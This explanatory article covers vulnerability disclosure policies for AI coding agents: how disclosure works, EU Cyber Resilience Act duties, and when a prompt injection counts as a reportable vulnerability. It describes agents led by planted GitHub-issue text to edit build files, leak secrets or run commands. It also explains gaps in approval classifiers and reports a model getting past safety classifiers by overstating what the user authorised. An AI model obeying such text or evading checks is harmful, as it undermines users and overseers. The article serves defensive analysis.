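# Vulnerability disclosure policies for AI agents that can write code

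## What is a disclosure policy, and what changes when an agent can write code?

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published set of rules for reporting security flaws in a product. The product's maker uses it to state where to send a report, which flaws count, what testing outsiders may do and how soon they can expect an answer. Open-source projects conventionally keep theirs in a file named SECURITY.md in the code repository. Such policies existed before coding agents, which are products that use a language model to read a codebase and then change files, run commands or open pull requests (proposed changes that take effect only if someone accepts them).

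CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order from the US cybersecurity agency that binds only federal agencies, describes what happens without a disclosure policy. People who find a flaw don't know where to report it, hear nothing back, or fear a lawsuit. Some give up, and others publish the flaw before anyone has fixed it. Many policies address the fear of lawsuits with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

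A bug bounty pays for eligible reports. CISA treats it as optional and separate from a disclosure policy. Payment attracts people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but it can also bring in more poor reports. Where a maker has both, the bounty's scope can be narrower than the policy's, so a refusal to pay does not by itself mean that the maker rejects the flaw.

### One report from start to finish

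Suppose a developer maintains a small open-source library, and a stranger files an issue (a public bug report) against it. Most of the issue describes a real bug in how the library reads dates, but one paragraph, written for software rather than people, contains a request to change the file that controls how the project builds its releases. The developer tells her coding agent to fix the issue. The agent fixes the date bug, makes the other change, and pushes both to the repository. According to its documentation, the agent will ask before changing build files, but it did not ask. A security researcher notices and decides to tell the agent's maker.

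The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker and the two agree when to publish it. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The researcher has already discovered the flaw, so he now looks for the maker's policy and follows it. If the agent's repository has none, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* advises him to open a public issue that asks for a security contact and contains nothing about the flaw. The details are kept private at first because, as GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* explains, releasing them too early gives attackers a blueprint.

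The maker should acknowledge the report quickly, even if nobody is free to investigate. Staff then triage the report by checking that it falls within the policy, trying to reproduce the flaw and ranking it against other pending work. GitHub recommends keeping the reporter involved during triage, since they have probably tried variations the maker has not thought of, and during the repair, since they may know ways around the fix. Once a fix exists, the maker publishes an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix, and credits the reporter. If the maker repairs the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, users have no reason to update quickly. If the maker never replies, or asks for too long a delay, GitHub considers it acceptable for the reporter to publish alone.

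The advisory will often carry a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers, and many of them are makers numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the CNA whose scope fits best, often the maker, the first chance to assign a number or decline. The identifier usually comes with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. In the current version, 9.0 and above is "critical". NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

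The library's date fault needed none of this because it is only a bug. The software gives wrong answers, but nobody gains power from them. CERT/CC and the CVE Program define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE rules add that a condition should count only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker greater access. The classification therefore depends partly on what the maker has promised. A limit that the maker promises the product will enforce is a security boundary. A maker can set out these boundaries in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control, what is trusted and what is protected. In the invented case, the documentation makes an explicit promise about build files. Without that promise, the researcher would have found it harder to argue that the flaw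 was a vulnerability.

### Model and harness

A coding agent consists of a model, the trained network that produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around it that runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents and finds that all of them had to settle the same seven matters. One is safety and permissions, which covers what runs, what needs the user's consent and what is forbidden. The agents handle this very differently. Mini-SWE-agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has limits on cost and on the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, meaning isolation enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine.

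The model and the harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the maker's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. The harness performs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for a single request. In the invented case, the stranger's issue entered the prompt as a tool result, and the model requested the edit to the build file as another tool call. The model can read or change files only through the harness, so the harness could have blocked the edit.

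One way to stop a change is an approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent before the agent acts. Anthropic's security documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a manual mode that asks before edits and most commands, a mode that accepts edits in the working folder without asking, and an auto mode in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. According to the documentation, the agent's file tools in manual mode ask before they read or write outside the folder where the session started, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere her account can unless a sandbox restricts it.

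### Forms of write access

Write access is permission to change files, branches, settings or published packages, directly or through commands. An attacker who steers an agent can change anything the agent has write access to.

| Where the agent can write | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|
| Working folder: the project's files on the developer's machine | Altered source code, and altered rules files, which agents load as standing instructions in later sessions |
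| Shell: the command line | Whatever the developer's account can do, including reading stored keys, installing software and changing files outside the project |
| Branches: parallel versions of the code in a shared repository | A way into code that other people will run, if review or branch protection fails |
| Build pipeline: the automatic jobs that test and release the code | The organisation's secrets and deployment credentials, and control over what goes into a release |
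| Package registry: the store from which others install the code | Code that runs on the machines of people who install the package |

The rows overlap. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that some files in an ordinary project folder run automatically when someone builds or installs the software, so permission to edit files can turn into permission to run commands. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding from experiments. Removing the agent's terminal did not fully solve the problem, because the agent could still write harmful code that the developer would later run herself. With the terminal available, the assistants they attacked searched for cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed login settings. Between 41% and 84% of their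 attacks succeeded on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which are now outdated.

Build pipelines deserve particular attention because nobody may be watching the agent. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) studied setups in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without prior human approval while the agent holds the repository's credentials. They ran eleven attack scenarios in live workflows, using agents from four AI providers. Two attacks that used configuration files on GitHub also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

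### Prompt injection

The paragraph in the stranger's issue is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's own prompt. This threat is usually minor on a developer's laptop, where the person typing already controls the machine, but it matters more for a shared bot that takes requests from anyone. An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists documents, web pages, tickets, logs and tool outputs among the carriers, and OWASP adds pull request comments, error messages and release notes for dependencies. Injections can also arrive through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools and data. *CARI* (2026) recounts that much of the earlier work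 on repositories planted the text before the agent started. Newer attacks deliver it during the run, in a tool's output.

A model cannot reliably ignore instructions from strangers. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model has no such separation. It processes its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Makers label the parts of a prompt, and in Bolin's account the labels indicate how much weight each part should have, with the maker's instructions above the user's. But a model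 learns to respect these labels imperfectly, through training, and no mechanism guarantees that it will. David C therefore thinks the problem may never go away entirely, and recommends limits in the conventional software around the model, which for a coding agent is the harness.

Measured attack success rates vary widely. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, an automated judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, averaged over many models. One of them, GPT-5, often treated the planted text as a legitimate first step of the job. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a developer who gets the fix she asked for may see nothing wrong. Newer models do far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general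 test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Even that rate is useful to an attacker who can file issues on thousands of repositories for free.

### Four assumptions that agents strain

Coordinated disclosure developed around conventional software. It works best when a flaw can be reproduced reliably, a patch can remove it, one vendor is responsible for it, and the user did not authorise the resulting action. Coding agents make each of these conditions harder to meet.

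A maker confirms a report by reproducing the flaw. If the harness checks file paths wrongly, the check will fail for the maker just as it did for the researcher. But a model's output comes from sampling, a weighted random choice among possible next tokens, so the same issue may steer the agent on one run and not on the next. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a system that operates a graphical interface, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An attack that works on 17.8% of independent tries will fail five times in a row about 38% of the time, so five failed tries tell the maker little. The product and its settings matter as much as the number of attempts, so a report that names only the model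 may be impossible to check.

Patching is awkward for a related reason. Retraining can make a model obey planted text less often, but there may be no version in which the flaw is gone. Harness flaws are easier to fix, though even there a fix can be less final than it looks. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a series of findings that Elad Meged of Novee Security reported in Anthropic's agent for build pipelines. Anthropic fixed each flaw and paid bounties. Each fix also moved the line between safe and unsafe actions, which suggested to Meged where to look next, and in the final round he was still recovering secrets. In his view, prompt injection only delivered the attacks, and the vulnerabilities were in the harness, where one component relied on another's earlier check that something was safe. The CVE Program's rules address part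 of this problem by allowing a CNA to treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability.

The finder must also decide whom to tell. The invented case could involve the company that trained the model, the maker of the harness, the service that hosts the repository and the author of any MCP server in use. There are gaps between their responsibilities. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP tools must enforce their own limits. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server. Conventional products also contain other people's components, and CERT/CC has long had advice for cases with several parties, so the difference is one of degree, though considerable. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found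 that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder must notify every affected developer, using forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the product through which the user reached it. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

The last assumption is that the user never agreed to what the attacker did. Here the developer told the agent to fix the issue, and it pushed the changes with her permissions. Suppose she had also switched on a mode that accepts edits without asking. The agent's maker could argue that she chose the setting, and could cite the CVE Program's rule that well-documented, non-default changes by an authorised user should not count as vulnerabilities. The researcher could reply that the developer agreed to skip approval prompts for her own task, not for a stranger's.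 The same rules do count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, so the answer may depend largely on who chose the mode. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, so a user who has changed nothing may never have seen an approval prompt for the disputed edit.

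## What do standards and law require of a disclosure policy?

A maker writes its own disclosure policy but can start from several published models, most of which are voluntary. The main exception for coding agents is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which regulates the security of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, companies that supply such products commercially in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy.

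### Voluntary standards and templates

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker receives vulnerability reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. A second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither standard binds a maker unless a law or contract adopts it.

CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for US federal agencies, which must have one under the 2020 directive. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Policy Resources* lists it as a useful starting point for other organisations. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It is advice for software manufacturers and online services, and its publishers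 accept that expectations differ for open-source maintainers. Companies that sign CISA's voluntary Secure by Design Pledge also take on the goal of launching a disclosure policy.

The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes coordinated disclosure as the right model for most open-source projects and notes that people and AI both make mistakes when they write software.

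Foudil and Shafranovich's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (RFC 9116) defines security.txt, a text file that an organisation places at a fixed address on its website so that a researcher or a program can find its security contact. The file must include the contact and an expiry date, and may link to the disclosure policy and a page of thanks. The RFC is informational rather than a formal internet standard, so these requirements bind only organisations that choose to use the format. It recommends digitally signing the file because an attacker who takes over the website could redirect reports to himself. A coding agent that exists only as a code repository may have no website, in which case its SECURITY.md file can provide the contact instead.

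These documents overlap heavily. The table shows the elements that recur in them, and which ones the law makes compulsory.

| Element | What it is for | US federal agencies | Commercial makers under the EU Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Gets the report to someone who can act on it | Required | Required; automated tools cannot be the only channel |
| Scope | Tells researchers what they may test, and how | Required; since September 2022 it must cover every internet-accessible system | No rule |
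| Report contents | Lets staff reproduce the flaw and rank it | Required; agencies must accept anonymous reports | No rule |
| Response time | Tells the reporter when to expect an answer | The template promises an acknowledgement within three business days | No deadline for answering a reporter |
| Safe harbour | Reassures researchers who fear a lawsuit | Required | No rule |
| Publication | Lets users learn of the flaw and protect themselves | The template asks researchers to allow a reasonable time for repair first | Required once a security update is available, with a limited right to delay |
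| Credit | Rewards people who may receive no payment | Not in the template | No rule |

The 2026 guide goes further than the template on how a company should behave. CISA and its partners advise against non-disclosure agreements that cover every report, and against fixing flaws silently. They recommend a reporting channel separate from customer support, whose staff might overlook reports or disclose them by accident. They also recommend letting the researcher check the fix, and searching the product for other flaws of the same class. They warn that a long period of secrecy does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that leaks become more likely as more parties know. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact an unresponsive vendor, whether or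 not a patch exists.

Some of this advice fits coding agents badly. The 2026 guide lists making changes to a system and accessing it repeatedly among the activities that a policy may prohibit. Those limits are sensible for a government website, but coding agents are designed to make changes, and a researcher may need dozens of attempts to show how often an injection succeeds. A maker that copied the list unaltered for a cloud-hosted agent would forbid much of the testing that the product needs. The advice on report contents also has a gap. CISA's two documents call for a description, the likely impact and a demonstration or steps to reproduce the flaw, but they don't call for the model version, the permission settings or the number of failed attempts.

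A policy's scope is harder to define when several companies supply one agent. CISA tells agencies to leave a supplier's system out of the policy unless the supplier has authorised testing. By the same logic, a company whose harness relies on another company's model can authorise testing of the harness but not of the model provider's servers.

### The EU duty to have a policy

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software, so it covers an agent that developers install on their own machines. The Act also covers remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the product's maker designed that processing or had it designed. A company that makes both the harness and the model service behind it will therefore probably have to treat the two as one product. The product does not include cloud services that another company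 designs independently.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act may not cover agents that run entirely in the provider's cloud. According to its recitals, the Act covers a cloud service only where a product depends on that service to perform its functions. A company that offers the same agent in a terminal and on a website could therefore owe the Act's duties only for the terminal version. Separate EU rules on network security cover many cloud services. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission published guidance on the Act's scope and duties on 27 July 2026.

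From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated disclosure and provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risk they pose, and ship security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Once an update is available, it must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do, but it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

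The Act's binding provisions do not list what the policy must contain. They include no safe harbour and no deadline for replying to a researcher, so a maker could probably comply with a policy that contains much less than CISA's template. The 2026 guide overstates the Act in saying that all suppliers operating in the EU must maintain a policy. The duty applies only to manufacturers of products within the Act's scope, and it has not yet taken effect.

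Under one provision, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share any fix it has written. This will cover an open-source library inside the harness, for example, but it is less clear whether it also covers a model that the harness reaches over the internet.

Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements, apart from the reporting duty, unless their makers substantially modify them after that date. Few coding agents are likely to keep this exemption for long. A security patch does not normally count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can if it changes the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, or if it raises the level of risk. Calling an agent a "preview" would not help much either, because makers may release unfinished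 software that falls short of the requirements only with a visible warning and only for the time needed for testing.

### Reporting exploited flaws within 24 hours

The reporting duty came first, and it covers products of any age. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it on a system without the owner's consent. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attacker taking control of the channel that distributes updates.

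| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The maker must also inform affected users. Reports go through a single online platform to a national incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened on the day the duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), and makers have to enter each notification by hand because it has no programming interface. A maker normally reports in the member state where it takes most decisions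 about product security. If it has no main establishment in the EU, as may be true of some American makers, it reports in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, then its distributor, and finally in the country with the most users.

The 24 hours start when a manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation or a severe incident. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when, after a prompt initial assessment, it is reasonably certain that either has occurred. A researcher's email therefore does not automatically start the 24 hours, and a previously unknown flaw does not trigger the duty without evidence of malicious use. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* applies the same principle to vulnerabilities found through good-faith research.

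In the invented case from the previous section, a stranger planted the hostile paragraph in someone else's project, and the agent acted on it. Once the agent's maker has confirmed this, it has evidence of an attack on a real user. If the maker accepts that the missing approval prompt was a vulnerability, it must send the early warning within 24 hours, probably long before a fix exists. If the researcher had instead planted the paragraph in his own test repository, the maker would have an ordinary report to triage, with no legal deadline.

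Early reporting is in tension with the secrecy of coordinated disclosure, because the team that receives a notification normally forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the team to delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances, including when the flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays on 11 December 2025, according to its page on reporting under the Act.

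Researchers will be able to report voluntarily to a CSIRT or ENISA, and if they report active exploitation, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, and the article that provides for them applies only from December 2027. The reporting route may change before then, because in June 2026 the Council of the European Union was still negotiating the cybersecurity provisions of a wider package of digital reforms, including a proposed national entry point. According to Digital Policy Alert, a provision aligning the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 2 August 2026. That requirement concerns AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and writing code does not by itself put an agent in that class.

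### Paid agents, free agents and volunteer projects

The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial activity, so the maker of a paid coding agent has all of a manufacturer's duties. Other signs are charging more than cost for technical support, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the July guidance also counts paid enterprise editions as a sign.

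Whether a company that releases a free agent is a manufacturer therefore depends on how it makes money. If it gives away the harness under an open licence and earns money from the models or subscriptions that people use with it, it is probably a manufacturer, because it monetises other services through the software. If it earns nothing from an open-source agent, it is not a manufacturer, but it may be an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. Some foundations are also stewards.

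An individual cannot be a steward, and people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act. Putting code in a public repository does not count as placing it on the market. A volunteer project stays outside the Act as long as the people running it do not monetise it. It can accept donations, but accepting more than its costs may count as commercial activity if the aim is profit.

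| Duty | Paid agent, or free agent that a company monetises | Unmonetised open-source agent with a steward | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027, so far as the steward takes part in development | None |
| Report severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027, if they affect systems that the steward provides for development | None |
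| Have a policy | From 11 December 2027: a coordinated disclosure policy | From 11 December 2027: a documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and good handling of flaws | None |
| Fix flaws and publish details | From 11 December 2027 | No direct duty, but the policy must address remediation and the sharing of information | None |
| Fines | Yes, though small firms are exempt if they miss the 24-hour deadline | None | None |

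Stewards' duty to report appears to start on 11 December 2027, later than manufacturers'. Help Net Security and Mondaq both give that date, and it fits the text of the Act, because the article that extends reporting to stewards is not among those that apply early. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) can cause confusion because it describes the two duties together and gives no separate date for stewards.

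The law will still affect volunteers in some ways. A company that builds a volunteer's harness or library into its own product must check the component with due care, report any vulnerability it finds to the volunteer and share its fix. The volunteer has no legal duty to respond, and the company must deal with the flaw in its own product either way. But if the project has no private contact, the company may have to report an unpatched flaw in a public issue, so a short SECURITY.md is worth having even where no law requires it.

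### Prompt injection in the official texts

None of these texts mentions prompt injection. This hardly matters for security.txt, which only directs people to a contact. The omission is more striking in the 2026 guide, which does not discuss AI even though coding agents were already in wide use when it appeared. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the bodies behind the guide, had already published David C's warning about prompt injection, but his advice is about how to design systems, not which reports a maker should accept.

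The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives an agent's maker less freedom than the CVE Program does to decide what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition depends on a security policy, which the maker largely writes. The Act's definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this includes an agent that obeys hostile text in an issue, even if the documentation warns that it might. The Act's security requirements support this reading, since a product must protect commands, programs and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised.

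The Act will also require manufacturers to supply their products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. An injection that a sandbox contains might not meet that test, while one that reaches the build pipeline probably would. If every successful injection counted, nobody could lawfully supply a coding agent in the EU, because no model can resist them all. National authorities will have to decide how much weight to give a manufacturer's assessment.

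The reporting rules are easier to apply to a flaw that nobody can fully remove. The deadline for the final report runs from the date of a "corrective or mitigating measure", so a maker that adds an approval prompt can complete its report without showing that the model now resists the attack. The rules on severe incidents may also cover attacks that the maker does not regard as exploiting a vulnerability. An incident that harms a product's ability to protect data or functions is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running on a user's systems. If an attacker used a planted issue to make an agent install malware, the maker might have to report the incident even if it maintained that the agent had worked as designed.

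## When is a prompt injection a reportable vulnerability?

Many disclosure and bounty policies now require researchers to show that planted text not only influenced the model but also led the agent to cross a security boundary, for example by acting without a confirmation that the product requires. GitHub's bounty rules for its coding assistant, Copilot, take this approach. A maker that answers a report by saying its agent worked as designed is usually applying this test.

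### Five questions

The test is easier to apply as a sequence of questions. The invented case from the first section, in which a stranger's issue led an agent to change a build file without asking, shows how they work.

1. Who controlled the text? It must be someone other than the person whose agent read it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, define an attack by its victim: the text tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. In the invented case, a stranger wrote the issue.
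2. What did the agent do? An odd sentence in a reply matters less than an edit, a command or a network request. Here the agent changed a build file and pushed the change.
3. Had the user or a policy allowed it? Permission can come from an approval prompt, a setting or an organisation's rules. The developer had asked only for a fix to the issue.
4. Which promised limit failed? The promise may stand in the product's documentation, in its threat model or in a setting that the product claims to enforce. The agent's documentation promised an approval prompt for build files, and none appeared.
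5. What harm followed, or could have followed? Whoever controls the build file can alter what the project releases to its users.

Most cases depend on whether the injection made the agent exceed a limit its maker had promised. If it didn't, the maker can call the result unfortunate but expected, even when the harm is serious.

### Four invented cases

In each of these cases, the text comes from a stranger's issue.

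| What happened | Had the user or a policy allowed it? | Which promised limit failed? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests an insecure library that the issue recommended, and the developer approves the change | Yes, she approved this change | None | Not a vulnerability |
| With automatic edits on, the agent rewrites an unrelated file in the repository it was working on | Yes, through the setting | None | Usually not a vulnerability |
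| The agent's change reaches a protected branch, which should accept only reviewed changes, and nobody has reviewed it | No | The required review | Vulnerability |
| The agent reads a secret from another repository | No | The agent's confinement to one repository | Vulnerability, if the product promises that confinement |

GitHub's rules for Copilot lead to the same four results, but small changes in the facts can reverse them.

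An approval covers only what the developer could see. If the approval prompt showed her one change and the harness applied another, the confirmation failed and she has a vulnerability to report. But if she saw the change that was applied and not the reason for it, her review still worked as promised, even though she lacked information that would have helped her. For example, GitHub's website does not display certain comments in the source text of an issue, but an agent usually receives them. The developer may therefore see an ordinary bug report and have no reason to distrust the agent's suggestion.

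The automatic edit is the hardest case. It can do as much damage as the protected-branch case, because some project files run automatically when someone builds the software. Whether it is reportable depends on whether the maker promises in its documentation to show a confirmation prompt for such files in every mode. It may also depend on whether the maker or the developer chose the automatic mode.

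For the protected branch, the researcher has to check whose permissions the agent used. If the agent acted through an account that is allowed to skip review, the repository host enforced its rule correctly, and the problem may lie in the developer's settings. A test with an account that cannot skip review would show whether the agent can get around the rule without that permission.

Whether a prompt injection is reportable depends on what the vendor promised, not on the harm done, and a stolen secret is the clearest example. If a cloud agent is confined to one repository, it crosses a boundary when it reads a secret from another. An agent that connects through GitHub's MCP server uses the developer's own credentials, and GitHub states that the server can reach whatever the developer can reach. That agent breaks no promise by reading from the second repository, though the developer loses the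 same secret. Nakibly and Babo cite an earlier demonstration in which a malicious public issue led an agent using that server to leak private repositories.

### Why influence alone does not count

The main argument for the test is that nobody can fully prevent injected text from influencing an agent. One reason is that models cannot separate instructions from data, as David C explains. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. NVIDIA's researchers advise developers to "assume prompt injection" and restrict what the agent can do. A maker that has designed its product on this assumption learns little from another demonstration and has no patch to ship in response.

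Attack texts are also easy to vary. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested coding agents against malicious issues. According to Promptfoo's summary, *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers turned six ordinary issues into 696 malicious ones, and the agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs. If every text that worked counted as a separate vulnerability, a maker could receive hundreds of reports about one weakness.

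Steering an agent with text is often legitimate. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents, and confirmed 2,281 examples, of which only 43 were attacks. In two thirds, projects used hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Others set the language and tone of an AI reviewer or kept agents out of sections meant for people. An agent that responds to such text is doing what the project wants, so responding to hidden text cannot by itself count as a vulnerability.

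### When the model's judgement is the only limit

The argument against the test is that it assumes a limit outside the model. That assumption is reasonable when a person approves each action or a sandbox blocks it, but much less so when another model gives the approval, as the classifier does in Claude Code's default auto mode. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the mode also uses probes to check tool results for injected instructions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) points out that the classifier receives the tool calls but not their results, so it doesn't see text planted in the results. But the classifier is still a language model, and it can misjudge a call.

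Whether such a misjudgement counts as a vulnerability depends on what the maker has promised. If the maker states in its documentation that the classifier will stop an agent from sending private data to strangers, an attack that gets data out has crossed a boundary. If the maker describes the classifier only as "an additional layer of defense", the phrase in Anthropic's card, such an attack arguably breaks no promise. A maker that replaces enforced limits with a model's judgement then has to accept fewer reports, which is a perverse result.

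Experiments suggest that the model is often the main barrier to these attacks. Singh and colleagues found that when an attack on Cursor, Claude Code or Codex failed, it was almost always because the model refused, not because the software around it blocked the attack. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Codex 1,920 times in repositories containing poisoned files. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the harmful code had run.

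A model can also get around a check when nobody is attacking it. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. These incidents are not injections because no attacker controlled the text, but they show that a check is weak if it accepts the agent's own account of what the user allowed.

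Not every successful injection deserves an advisory, but a maker that leaves the final decision to a model should state what that model is supposed to stop. Otherwise the automatic-edit case can never qualify, however much damage the edit does.

### Delivery and flaw

Some failures that look like the model's have a cause that the maker can repair. Elad Meged's findings in Anthropic's build-pipeline agent came from a wider set of tests, in which he attacked agents in three vendors' own repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), which covered the work when Novee presented it at the Black Hat conference in August, identifies the other two vendors as Google and OpenAI. Meged told Help Net Security that in every case the injection delivered the attack, but the flaw lay in how the harness decided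 what to trust.

A harness might approve a command because it only reads data, and a later step might post the agent's output on a public page by default. Each decision is defensible, but together they publish whatever the command read. In Google's agent, the harness failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured, and the advisory that includes this finding has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. In workflows built on OpenAI's agent, one stage could leave material in a shared folder that the next stage treated as trusted. Meged's remedy is to check something again when a component uses it, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". He also thinks paying a bounty for each bypass can make a problem look fixed when the underlying design has not changed.

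HiddenLayer, an AI security company, likewise attributes many of the most significant attacks on coding agents to design decisions in the harness.

Meged's distinction helps a researcher say which limit failed. A maker can easily dismiss a report that the model followed a hidden comment. A report that the harness published the output of a command it had approved only for reading is harder to dismiss, because it describes a decision the maker can change. Such a flaw is also often easier to reproduce, because the researcher can ask the agent directly, as its user, to make the same tool call and see whether the harness stops it, without needing the injection to work each time.

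The distinction does not cover every case. Meged was describing his own findings, in pipelines where no person checks each step and the harness has to act as the boundary. The unsafe actions that Singh and colleagues tested included installing a dependency, which developers ask agents to do every day. If a harness has no rule against that, no decision about trust has gone wrong. A researcher could call the missing rule a design flaw but would struggle to report it under the boundary test.

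### How often must an attack work?

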